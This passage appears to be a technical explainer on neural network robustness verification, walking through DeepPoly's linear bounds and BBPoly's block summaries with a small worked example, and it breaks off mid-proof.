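# Block summaries in neural network verification: trading precision for speed in deep networks

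## What a robustness verifier computes and why depth makes it slow

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone tries. For image classifiers, the usual requirement is robustness: small changes to an image must not change the class the network assigns to it. Networks that do well on ordinary test images can still fail this requirement, because an attacker can sometimes change the network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice.

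These networks consist of affine layers with ReLU layers between them. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. Fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, are affine, and so are convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from a small patch. A ReLU layer keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is the only nonlinear part of these networks, and it makes them hard to verify.

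A common way to prove robustness is to compute bounds on every neuron and trace those bounds back through all earlier layers to the input. This works well on shallow networks but gets very slow on deep ones. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the network into blocks and crosses each block in a single step, which saves time but might lose precision.

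### Proof, counterexample or no answer

A robustness verifier takes a network, an image and a perturbation size ε, the most by which each pixel may change. It checks whether the network gives every image within those limits the same class as the original. There are too many such images to check one by one, so the verifier has to analyze them all together as a set. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

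A classifier has one output neuron per class and picks the class with the largest output. To verify an image, the verifier must show that the correct class's output minus each other class's output stays above zero over the whole region. It computes a lower bound on each of these differences. If all the lower bounds are positive, no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class, and the image counts as verified. The verifier bounds each difference directly because two outputs often rise and fall together. Separate bounds would pair the lowest value of one output with the highest value of the other, even if no input in the region produces both.

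Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding exactly the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. They cite Reluplex, an early exact verifier that could take several hours on a single example for a network with 300 neurons.

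Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is a permitted perturbation that changes the class. An incomplete verifier replaces the hard parts of the network with simpler approximations that are guaranteed to contain every value the real network can produce. If every output in the resulting approximation gives the original class, the proof is valid. Otherwise, the verifier cannot tell whether a real attack exists or the approximation is just too loose.

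### DeepPoly's four bounds

DeepPoly, built by Singh and colleagues, is an incomplete verifier. It treats every hidden layer as two layers, an affine layer and a ReLU layer, and keeps four bounds for every neuron in each. The two concrete bounds are numbers l and u, and the neuron's value lies between them for every input in the region. The two symbolic bounds are linear expressions in terms of neurons in an earlier layer, one bounding the neuron's value from below and the other from above.

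For a neuron in an affine layer the symbolic bounds are exact, since a weighted sum is already a linear expression; the lower and the upper bound are both equal to it. For a ReLU neuron with input x and output y = max(0, x), the treatment depends on the concrete bounds l and u on x:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and DeepPoly sets both symbolic bounds to 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output always equals the input, and DeepPoly sets both symbolic bounds to x.
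- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: its input can be negative or positive within the region, and no single line fits both halves of the function.

Precision goes missing only at unstable neurons. There, DeepPoly uses the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve as the upper bound:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Any line y = λx with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. DeepPoly uses either λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. The area is ½·u·(u − l) for λ = 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) for λ = 1, so the lower bound is 0 for a neuron whose input range is mostly negative and x for one whose range is mostly positive. The vertical distance between the two lines is the relaxation gap. As x goes from l to u, the gap grows from 0 to u if λ = 0 and shrinks from −l to 0 if λ = 1.

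Although y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are both true, Singh and colleagues keep only one of these lower bounds to stop the number of bounds from growing exponentially. Suppose a later neuron is a sum of p unstable neurons with positive weights, and each of these has two lower bounds. Then the sum has 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, one for each combination, and the next layer multiplies that number again.

Concrete bounds come from back-substitution, which means replacing the neurons in a symbolic bound by their own symbolic bounds, moving towards the input. The sign of each coefficient decides which bound goes in. Take an upper bound of the form c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Where a weight is positive, a larger neuron value makes the sum larger, so DeepPoly inserts that neuron's upper bound; where the weight is negative, a smaller value makes the sum larger, so it inserts the lower bound. A lower bound on the sum needs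 the opposite choices. At the input layer only pixels remain, and the largest value of a linear expression over the region has a closed form. For coefficients aᵢ, a constant b and an original image with pixel values pᵢ, it is

b + Σ aᵢpᵢ + ε·Σ |aᵢ|,

because each pixel can push the value up by at most ε times the size of its coefficient.

One can also stop at any layer and insert the concrete bounds of its neurons, using the same rule about signs. Every stop gives a valid bound, but the last one is not always the tightest. Zhong and colleagues evaluate the expression at each layer they reach and keep the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. They describe this as DeepPoly's practice, although the formal rule in Singh and colleagues substitutes all the way back to the input and uses only the final value. This difference changes the numbers in the example below.

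CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as DeepPoly and is closely related to it. It also bounds each activation function by two lines, chooses between them by the sign of the coefficient and works back to the input. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines on a neuron to have the same slope. CROWN instead adapts the lines to each neuron, which increased the certified perturbation sizes by up to 26% over Fast-Lin in the reported experiments. Like DeepPoly, it also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. The DeepPoly experiments fix ε and count the images for which the proof succeeds, while CROWN looks for the largest ε it can certify for a given image.

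To count as proof, the bounds must also account for rounding in computer arithmetic, because a lower bound that has been rounded up may no longer be valid. DeepPoly handles this by storing each coefficient as a tiny interval and rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The example uses whole numbers and simple fractions, so rounding doesn't affect it.

### Two layers worked by hand

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network small enough to follow with pencil and paper, and Zhong and colleagues reuse it for their block method. The two inputs x1 and x2 lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. The rest of the network is:

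- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2 (affine)
- x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4)
- x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6 (affine)
- x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8)
- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10 (affine, the outputs)

The network is robust on this region if x11 exceeds x12 everywhere in it. We can see that it does, because x11 − x12 equals x9 + 1 and x9, a ReLU output, is never negative. A verifier has to prove this by computing bounds, starting from the first layer.

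Both x3 and x4 range over [−2, 2], so x5 and x6 are unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is 0.5x + 1. The two candidate lower lines leave equal areas, so the rule about areas gives no answer, and the two papers break the tie differently: Singh and colleagues take 0 and Zhong and colleagues take x. Following the choice that the block method uses,

x3 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and x4 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1,

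with concrete bounds of 0 and 2 for both x5 and x6. The concrete lower bound of 0 is safe even though the symbolic lower bounds x3 and x4 can go down to −2, because ReLU never returns a negative number.

To compute the upper bound on x8 = x5 − x6, the verifier can use the ranges from the nearest layer, the ReLU layer just before it. Because x5 has a positive coefficient and x6 a negative one, the largest possible value is the top of x5's range minus the bottom of x6's, which is 2 − 0 = 2.

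One step further back, x5 gives way to its upper line and x6 to its lower line:

x8 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) − x4.

With x3 and x4 anywhere in [−2, 2], this can reach 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is worse. Replacing x3 and x4 by their definitions gives the expression over the inputs:

x8 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 − (x1 − x2) = −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.

Its largest value is 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 3. That is better than 4 and still worse than the 2 that the nearest layer gave before any substitution. The same steps for the other bounds give these numbers:

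| Expression written over | Bounds on x7 | Bounds on x8 |
|---|---|---|
| x5 and x6 | 0 to 4 | −2 to 2 |
| x3 and x4 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |
| x1 and x2 | −2 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| Best found at any layer | 0 to 3 | −2 to 2 |

Substituting back to the input lowers the upper bound on x7 from 4 to 3. The nearest layer gives 4 because it allows x5 and x6 to both reach 2, which no input does. The expression over x3 and x4 is 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2. Replacing x3 and x4 with their sums over the inputs cancels x2 and leaves x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The purpose of back-substitution is to allow this kind of cancellation.

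For x8, stepping backwards loosens the upper bound instead. This bound needs a lower bound on x6, and the symbolic one is the line x4, which falls to −2 where the real x6 is 0. The step gains information about how x5 and x6 move together, but loses more by forgetting that x6 is never negative. If the analysis had broken the tie in favour of the lower line 0, the expression at the input would have been 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, with a maximum of 2, and no precision would have been lost. No rule that looks at one neuron at a time can determine which line is better for x6, because that depends on the sign with which a later neuron uses it. Keeping the best bound from every layer protects against this loss and takes little extra computation.

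### What the leading verifiers add

The range that DeepPoly computes for x8 is exact, since x8 reaches 2 at x1 = x2 = 1 and −2 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. Its upper bound of 3 for x7 is loose. When both ReLUs are active, x7 equals 2·x1, and when only one is active, x7 is a single sum of at most 2, so the true maximum is 2. If a specification requires x7 < 2.5, DeepPoly will fail to prove it even though the network satisfies it.

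Splitting the region fixes this. On the half where x1 ≤ 0, both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 1], so the upper lines fit more closely and the same calculation gives x7 ≤ 4/3. On the half where x1 ≥ 0, the bound is 8/3, which is still too high. Splitting that half again at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4 on the two pieces. All three pieces now satisfy the specification, and together they cover the region. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, builds a complete verifier from a fast incomplete method. Verifiers can also branch on an unstable neuron, handling its negative and positive cases separately, since ReLU is linear in each.

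The strongest verifiers of 2026 work this way. VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs every tool on the same benchmarks and on hardware of equal cost. In their report on this July's round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the best performers combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) with branch-and-bound, as in the year before. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, won the main track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck, which mixes several techniques and also tunes the slopes of its ReLU bounds, came second with 2,279. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool works. It computes a linear lower bound on the quantity that has to stay positive, and splits the region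 if the bound's minimum over it is not positive. A GPU can handle tens of thousands of the pieces at once.

The competition also gives a rough idea of how much the bounds can prove without splitting. One entry, SuperSimple, was a deliberately simple baseline that searches for an attack, then tries CROWN's bounds with and without tuned slopes, and gives up if they are inconclusive. In the main track it proved 544 properties, about a quarter of the 1,982 proved by the winner, α,β-CROWN. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and counted as a participant on only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

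Splitting still requires computing bounds, since each new piece needs its own. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. On the worst network, it ran out of time on one property in seven.

### The price of each extra layer

DeepPoly needs concrete bounds on an affine layer before it can choose the lines for the ReLU layer that follows. It therefore runs a separate back-substitution from every affine layer to the input.

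Suppose the network has n affine layers with at most N neurons each. The upper bounds on the neurons of the kth affine layer, written in terms of an earlier layer's neurons, form a table of coefficients with at most N rows and N columns. To carry these bounds back through an affine layer, the verifier multiplies the table by that layer's weight matrix. In the example, the upper bounds on x7 and x8 in terms of x3 and x4 have the coefficient rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), and the first affine layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The product has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5), which are the coefficients of x1 and x2 found above.

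Multiplying two such matrices in the ordinary way takes N³ multiplications. Crossing a ReLU layer is much cheaper, about N², because each ReLU neuron depends on a single predecessor and the step only rescales columns and adjusts constants. The analysis of layer k crosses about k affine layers on its way to the input, so it costs about k·N³. Adding this up over all layers gives

N³·(1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ ½·n²·N³,

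or O(n²·N³), the figure that Zhong and colleagues give for DeepPoly as a whole. The lower bounds need tables of their own, which doubles the work and leaves the growth the same.

Verification time grows with the square of the depth n, so a network twice as deep takes four times as long to verify. Running the network once on one image takes about n·N² multiplications, so doubling the depth only doubles the running time. For a fully connected network with 20 affine layers of 1,000 neurons, one run takes about 20 million multiplications, while computing the upper bounds alone takes about 200 billion.

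Width also slows the verifier, in principle more than depth does, because N is cubed in the formula. But in experiments DeepPoly handled wide networks better than the formula suggests, partly because convolutional layers have few connections per neuron. The largest network that Singh and colleagues tested had 88,500 hidden neurons but only six hidden layers, and none of their networks had more than nine. When Zhong and colleagues ran the CPU version of DeepPoly on ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, a single image took around 40 hours. A robustness study needs results on a hundred images or more, so at that speed it would run for months on one machine.

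Memory is the other constraint. The verifier traces each new layer's bounds back through every earlier layer, so it must keep all the layers' symbolic bounds in memory until the analysis ends. It also needs memory for the tables of coefficients it temporarily holds during the tracing. If the expressions for a layer of 100,000 neurons involve every neuron of another layer that size, a full table has ten billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. In convolutional layers, many of these entries are zero, at least for the first few steps back, but the expressions include more neurons with every layer they cross.

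Singh and colleagues already suggested two ways to reduce the computation: tracing only some of the neurons back to the input, or stopping at a chosen layer and using the concrete bounds there. Either option can miss cancellations that appear only further back, like the one that lowered the bound on x7 from 4 to 3. GPU implementations shorten the running time, but it still grows with the square of n. This still matters because DeepPoly is among the most widely used verifiers of its kind, according to Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*.

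## Cutting a network into blocks and summarising each block

Stopping a trace early saves time by ignoring the layers nearest the input. BBPoly (Bounded-Block Poly) can still trace bounds all the way back, but it crosses several layers in one step. Zhong and colleagues built it on the CPU version of DeepPoly. They kept DeepPoly's four bounds per neuron and its rules for ReLU neurons, but changed how back-substitution moves through the layers.

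Zhong and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Singapore, presented the tool at the Asian Symposium on Programming Languages and Systems in October 2021. Zhong (2021) notes in *BBPoly*, a talk announcement, that function summaries from program analysis inspired the work. *Yuyi Zhong's homepage* lists BBPoly as the first tool in a project to build a configurable verification platform. Two later tools are ARENA, which looks for counterexamples as well as proofs, and REDNet, which shrinks a network before another verifier analyzes it.

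### Function summaries in program analysis

A static analyzer checks a program for bugs without running it. This can be slow when many places in the program call the same function. The analyzer could replace each call with a copy of the function's body, but the copies multiply. If function A calls B twice and B calls C twice, A ends up with four copies of C, and each further level of such calls doubles the number again.

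In *Two Approaches to Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis*, Sharir and Pnueli (1978) described a way around this that they called the functional approach. The analyzer first works out how the information at a procedure's exit depends on the information at its entry. It then treats every call to the procedure as a "super operation" and applies that relation instead of analyzing the body again.

Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) describes a modern version. Infer, the company's static analyzer, summarises a function as pairs of a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds before the function runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. In the Android app of the search engine DuckDuckGo, for example, one function looks up an item in a database, and its summary is roughly "if the database object exists, the result is either a valid item or null".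 The calling code passes the result straight to another function, whose precondition requires a valid item. Infer finds the bug by comparing the two summaries.

BBPoly treats a block of layers like a function and each back-substitution through the block like a call to that function. A block's summary can be reused even though the network runs each layer only once per image, because DeepPoly starts a new back-substitution from every affine layer. In a network with 18 affine layers, 15 back-substitutions start beyond the third one, and if they all go back to the input, each of them crosses the first three layers.

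### Where the cuts go

The block size σ is the number of affine layers in a block. Zhong and colleagues mostly use σ = 3, which cuts a network with nine affine layers into three blocks. The first block starts at the input, and every later block starts at a ReLU layer. All blocks end at an affine layer. With six affine layers and σ = 3, the cuts look like this:

| Block | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
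| 1 | the input | the third affine layer |
| 2 | the ReLU layer after the third affine layer | the sixth affine layer |

A summary therefore never includes the ReLU layer between two blocks. The verifier crosses that layer separately, using the ordinary ReLU bounds.

Zhong and colleagues chose not to end blocks at ReLU layers, even though every hidden layer of the network ends with one, because doing so takes more computation and makes the bounds no more precise. Suppose the verifier has an expression over N ReLU neurons and has to rewrite it over the N neurons at the start of the previous block. Replacing each neuron with an expression of N terms takes N² multiplications. If the verifier goes back through the ReLU layer first, neurons whose bound is the constant 0 drop out, and each such neuron saves N multiplications. DeepPoly's rules often set ReLU bounds to 0. If 300 of 1,000 neurons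 drop out, the verifier saves 300,000 of the million multiplications for that expression, provided the implementation skips zeros.

Both cuts give the same expression. The lines that bound a ReLU neuron never slope downwards, so crossing the ReLU layer never flips the sign of a coefficient. The verifier therefore picks the same bounds on the affine neurons behind that layer, whether it crosses the layer separately or as part of a summary.

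Residual networks such as ResNet18 need a different cut because they contain skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in later. If a block started between the two ends of a skip connection, some of the values reaching the block's end would bypass its start layer, so expressions over the start layer alone could not represent them.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this by treating each group of layers spanned by a skip connection as its own block. In their division of ResNet18, blocks 2 to 9 are the network's eight residual blocks. Both paths through such a block begin at the same layer, so the verifier can add their coefficients. For example, if the path through the layers gives a neuron the upper bound 0.5·a − b + 1 over start neurons a and b, and the skip connection adds a, the combined upper bound is 1.5·a − b + 1.

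In other networks, σ is the same for every block. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could choose block sizes based on how the layers are connected. Larger blocks mean fewer steps, but their summaries involve more neurons. A convolutional neuron with a 3 × 3 filter depends on nine positions in each channel of the layer before it. After three such layers, with filters that move one position at a time, a neuron depends on a 7 × 7 patch, or 49 positions per channel. Block size also affects precision, in a way that can't be predicted from the number of steps alone.

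### Building a summary

A block summary consists of one pair of linear bounds for each neuron in the block's last layer. Call the neurons at the start of the block s₁, …, s_M and those at its end t₁, …, t_N. For each end neuron tⱼ, the summary has a lower expression Lⱼ and an upper expression Uⱼ:

Lⱼ = aⱼ + Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ·sᵢ and Uⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ Bⱼᵢ·sᵢ.

Whenever the network runs on an input from the region, the values that appear at the two ends of the block satisfy

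Lⱼ ≤ tⱼ ≤ Uⱼ.

That makes 2·N·(M + 1) numbers in all, counting the constants, however many layers lie in between.

BBPoly works through the network from input to output and builds each summary as it goes:

1. For each layer inside the block, it computes concrete bounds and chooses the ReLU lines by DeepPoly's rules.
2. At the block's last affine layer, it writes each neuron as a weighted sum of the ReLU neurons just before it and back-substitutes layer by layer to the start of the block.
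3. It stores the expressions it has at that point as the block summary.
4. It deletes the symbolic bounds of the layers inside the block, because later traces will use the summary instead.

The summary takes hardly any extra computation. The verifier also needs concrete bounds on the last affine layer, so it already has to run a full trace from that layer back past the start of the block. BBPoly only has to save a copy of the expressions as the trace passes that point. The memory saving comes from the deletion.

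BBPoly also has an optional step limit τ, which ends a trace after τ back-substitution steps and so could stop it before the summary is complete. In a block with σ = 3 that starts at a ReLU layer, the trace from the last affine layer needs four steps to reach the start because it crosses two ReLU layers and two affine layers. With τ = 3, it would stop one layer short. BBPoly therefore suspends the limit for the last layer of a block until it has stored the summary.

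In the example network, the block from x1 and x2 to x7 and x8 contains two affine layers, so σ = 2. Tracing x7 and x8 back to the inputs already gave the upper half of its summary. For the lower half, the trace takes the opposite line at each ReLU neuron:

x7 ≥ x3 + x4 and x8 ≥ x3 − (0.5·x4 + 1).

Replacing x3 by x1 + x2 and x4 by x1 − x2 completes the block summary:

| Neuron | Lower bound | Upper bound |
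|---|---|---|
| x7 | 2·x1 | x1 + 2 |
| x8 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 | −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1 |

This is 12 numbers, counting the zeros. BBPoly can now delete the symbolic bounds of x3, x4, x5 and x6.

The summary holds more information than a fixed range for each neuron, because its bounds depend on the input. At x1 = x2 = 1, it limits x7 to between 2 and 3 and x8 to between 1 and 2, and both true values are 2. At x1 = x2 = 0, the limits are 0 to 2 and −1 to 1, and both true values are 0.

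BBPoly stores the concrete bounds separately, 0 to 3 for x7 and −2 to 2 for x8. The summary alone gives a looser range for x8, −3 to 3, because its lower ReLU lines allow negative values for x5 and x6.

### One region, one summary

The affine steps in a summary are exact for any input, but the ReLU lines are valid only over a limited range. The line 0.5·x3 + 1 lies above ReLU(x3) only while x3 is between −2 and 2, the range the verifier computed for this region. The range may be different for another image, and then the old summary can be wrong.

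Suppose the next region has x1 between 1 and 3, with x2 still between −1 and 1. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, both x3 and x4 are 3, so x7 is 6. The old summary limits x7 to at most x1 + 2, which is 5, so a verifier that used it here could report a false property as proven. In the new region, x3 and x4 lie between 0 and 4, so neither ReLU neuron is unstable, and the correct summary is x7 = 2·x1 and x8 = 2·x2, which is exact. BBPoly has to compute the summaries again for every new image.

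An old summary remains valid on any part of its own region, including the smaller region around the same image for a smaller ε, but it isn't as tight as a new one. On the half of the original region where x1 ≤ 0, the old summary gives x7 ≤ 2, while recomputing the ReLU lines gives x7 ≤ 4/3. In branch-and-bound, splitting the region into three pieces and recomputing the bounds was enough to prove x7 < 2.5. With the old summary, no amount of splitting over the inputs would prove this, because any piece that contains x1 = 1 still has an upper bound of 3.

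BBPoly doesn't face this choice because it doesn't split regions, but branch-and-bound verifiers face a similar one with concrete bounds. The method in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) computes the concrete bounds on hidden neurons once for the whole region and reuses them for all the pieces. The bounds are looser than they could be, but the verifier processes more pieces in the same time, and in the reported experiments the extra speed outweighed the lost precision. Because the method branches on ReLU neurons, each split still removes the relaxation gap on one neuron even though the stored bounds stay the same.

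A function summary has a much longer life. Infer computes one without looking at the places that call the function, and any call that meets the precondition can use it. The summaries also survive changes elsewhere in the program. Facebook reports that Infer took about 22 minutes to analyze OpenSSL, a codebase of over 300,000 lines, and 41 seconds to analyze it again after a fix to one file. (Infer has since become slightly less strict about ignoring callers. Pichardie (2025), in *Enhancing Infer Compositional Analysis with Summary Specialization*, describes a technique that lets a summary use some assumptions about the calls.)

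BBPoly's summary of a block depends on the network's input and the blocks before it. The verifier cannot choose the linear bounds for the ReLUs in block 2 until it knows the ranges of the neurons there, and it gets those ranges by tracing back through block 1. It therefore has to build the summaries in order, beginning at the input. The analysis is modular in that later layers can treat a finished block as a unit, but the verifier cannot summarize a block in isolation and reuse that summary in every network or for every image.

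One could give a block summary a precondition like Infer's: every ReLU neuron inside the block must receive a value within the range the verifier used to choose that neuron's lines. Checking only the neurons at the start of the block would not be enough. In the example, x5 and x6 each range from 0 to 2, and those ranges alone would allow x7 to reach 4. Tracing back to the input shows that x7 is at most 3 in this region, and a block starting at x5 and x6 could use that tighter range for its ReLU lines. But at x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, outside the region, x5 and x6 are both 2, which is still within their old ranges, while x7 is 4, which exceeds its bound of 3.

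In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by reusing work differently. They store a template, which is a set of ranges for the neurons at some layer, and prove that the rest of the network gives the right class for every combination of values in those ranges. If a later region's ranges at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can stop there because the proof is complete. The method reuses the end of a proof, whereas a block summary shortens the way back through the beginning or middle of a network.

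Templates can match surprisingly often. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, Fischer and colleagues compared two regions around the same image. One allows any change inside a 2 × 2 patch, and the other allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1. The patch region doesn't fit inside the other at the input, because a patch pixel can change by more than 0.1. But its ranges fit inside the other region's ranges in 61% of cases by the first layer and 83% by the fifth.

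Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the share of regions fitting inside a template varies widely with the training method, the dataset and the type of perturbation. A template has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of the regions the template covers. When different neurons are unstable in different regions, a template that covers all those regions has so many unstable neurons that the proof is likely to fail.

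A block summary for several images would have the same problem. To cover both regions in the example, x1 must range from −1 to 3, and x3 and x4 from −2 to 4. The upper line on each ReLU neuron becomes (2/3)·(x + 2), and the upper bound on x7 becomes (4·x1 + 8)/3. The maximum of this bound on the original region is 4 instead of 3, and 4 is no better than the bound from the ranges of x5 and x6 before back-substitution.

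## Jumping over blocks during back-substitution

BBPoly uses a block summary whenever back-substitution from a later layer reaches the end of that block. It replaces the neurons there with their summary bounds and jumps to the block's start in one step, however many layers the block contains. BBPoly must jump over a finished block because it has already deleted the symbolic bounds of the layers inside.

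### The main loop

BBPoly handles the layers in order, from the input to the output. A ReLU layer needs no trace, since the concrete bounds on the affine layer before it determine its lines. For an affine layer, BBPoly runs a loop, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
for each affine layer k:
    pos   = the layer just before k
    expr  = k's weighted sums over the neurons at pos
    best  = concrete bounds from expr and the ranges at pos
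    steps = 0
    while pos is not the input:
        if pos is the last layer of a block:
            substitute that block's summary into expr     (a jump)
            pos = the start of that block
        else:
            substitute pos's own symbolic bounds into expr
            pos = the layer before pos
        steps = steps + 1
        if k ends a block and pos is the start of that block:
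            store expr as the block summary
        best = the tighter of best and the bounds from expr at pos
        if steps ≥ τ and k does not still owe a summary:
            stop tracing k
```

Inside its own block, a trace moves back one layer at a time, because those layers still have their symbolic bounds. After leaving the block, it repeatedly crosses the ReLU layer between two blocks using the ordinary ReLU lines, then jumps to the start of the earlier block.

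At each layer that back-substitution reaches, BBPoly has already computed the range of every neuron, so it can turn the current expression into concrete bounds and keep the tightest found so far. A jump skips the layers inside a block, so BBPoly has fewer bounds to choose from than DeepPoly.

### The jump from x7 and x8 to the input

In the example network, the output x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 lies beyond the block that runs from x1 and x2 to x7 and x8. Because x7 is never negative, x9 equals x7. The other ReLU neuron, x10, is unstable, since x8 ranges from −2 to 2, and its bounds are x8 ≤ x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1. Crossing the ReLU layer gives

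x11 ≤ x7 + (0.5·x8 + 1) + 1 = x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2.

The trace is now at the end of the block, so the next step is a jump. Both coefficients are positive, which means that BBPoly needs the upper bounds from the summary, x7 ≤ x1 + 2 and x8 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1:

x11 ≤ (x1 + 2) + 0.5·(−0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1) + 2 = 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5.

The right-hand side is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, so x11 ≤ 6. The lower bound works the same way, with the lower lines and the lower half of the summary. These are the results at each landing point:

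| Expression over | Lower bound on x11 | Upper bound on x11 |
|---|---|---|
| x9 and x10 | x9 + x10 + 1 ≥ 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 ≤ 6 |
| x7 and x8 | x7 + x8 + 1 ≥ −1 | x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 ≤ 6 |
| x1 and x2 | 2.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 ≥ −4 | 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5 ≤ 6 |
| Best | 1 | 6 |

Here the trace gives no tighter bound than the ranges of x9 and x10 alone. Going back layer by layer would lower the upper bound to 5.5, because the x6 terms partly cancel before a bound replaces x6.

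Keeping the best bound also matters for the robustness proof. Singh and colleagues treat x11 − x12, which must stay above zero, as one more affine neuron. In terms of x9 and x10, this difference is x9 + 1, so its lower bound is 1. In terms of x7 and x8, the lower bound is still 1. After the jump to the inputs, the expression is 2·x1 + 1, which can fall to −1. A verifier that used only this last expression would fail to prove the property, but BBPoly keeps the best bound, 1, so the proof succeeds.

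### A jump as a matrix product

BBPoly does this for all neurons of a layer at once. Suppose the trace has reached the ReLU layer at the start of its own block. Let r be the vector of neurons in that ReLU layer, t the affine neurons just before it, and s the neurons at the start of the previous block. The verifier has three sets of bounds:

- the current upper bounds on the layer it is tracing, M·r + c
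- the ReLU lines between the two blocks, P·t ≤ r ≤ Q·t + q
- the stored summary of the previous block, A·s + a ≤ t ≤ B·s + b

M has one row for each neuron in the traced layer and one column for each ReLU neuron. P and Q are diagonal because each ReLU neuron depends on only one affine neuron.

The sign of each coefficient decides whether a lower or an upper bound goes in, so the verifier has to split M. Let M⁺ be M with its negative entries set to zero, and M⁻ be M with its positive entries set to zero. Crossing the ReLU layer gives the coefficients and constants

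M₁ = M⁺·Q + M⁻·P and c₁ = M⁺·q + c.

The jump then splits M₁ in the same way:

M₂ = M₁⁺·B + M₁⁻·A and c₂ = M₁⁺·b + M₁⁻·a + c₁.

The new upper bounds are M₂·s + c₂. To carry lower bounds back, the verifier makes the opposite choices.

For x11, M is the row (1, 1) and c is 1. The upper ReLU lines have slopes 1 and 0.5 and constants 0 and 1, so M₁ = (1, 0.5) and c₁ = 2. The upper half of the summary has rows (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5) and constants 2 and 1. Multiplying gives M₂ = (0.75, 0.75) and c₂ = 4.5, as before.

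Zhong and colleagues write the operation as a product of three matrices: the current coefficients, the ReLU bounds and the summary. They adapt this notation from *Neural Network Robustness Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Singh and colleagues, 2020), which describes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. This notation leaves out the choice between lower and upper bounds. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues write the split into positive and negative coefficients explicitly in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*.

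An ordinary step through an affine layer doesn't need the split, because the lower and upper symbolic bounds of an affine neuron are the same weighted sum. A summary covers several layers and usually includes unstable neurons, so A and B differ.

Ignoring the signs would make the result wrong. Suppose a later neuron is −x8. Its largest value is 2, which it reaches at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The coefficient of x8 is negative, so an upper bound on −x8 needs the lower bound on x8:

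−x8 ≤ −(0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1) = −0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This is loose but true. If the verifier inserted the upper bound on x8 instead, it would get 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 − 1, which is at most 1. It could then "prove" that −x8 stays below 1.5, although the network violates this.

DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a tiny interval, and rounding can make that interval contain zero, which leaves the coefficient's sign uncertain. In that case, Singh and colleagues substitute the neuron's concrete range instead of a symbolic bound, because the concrete range is valid whatever the sign is.

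### Why the result is still a proof

Take one neuron y in the layer that BBPoly is tracing, and suppose the verifier has already shown that

y ≤ c + Σ wᵢ·tᵢ

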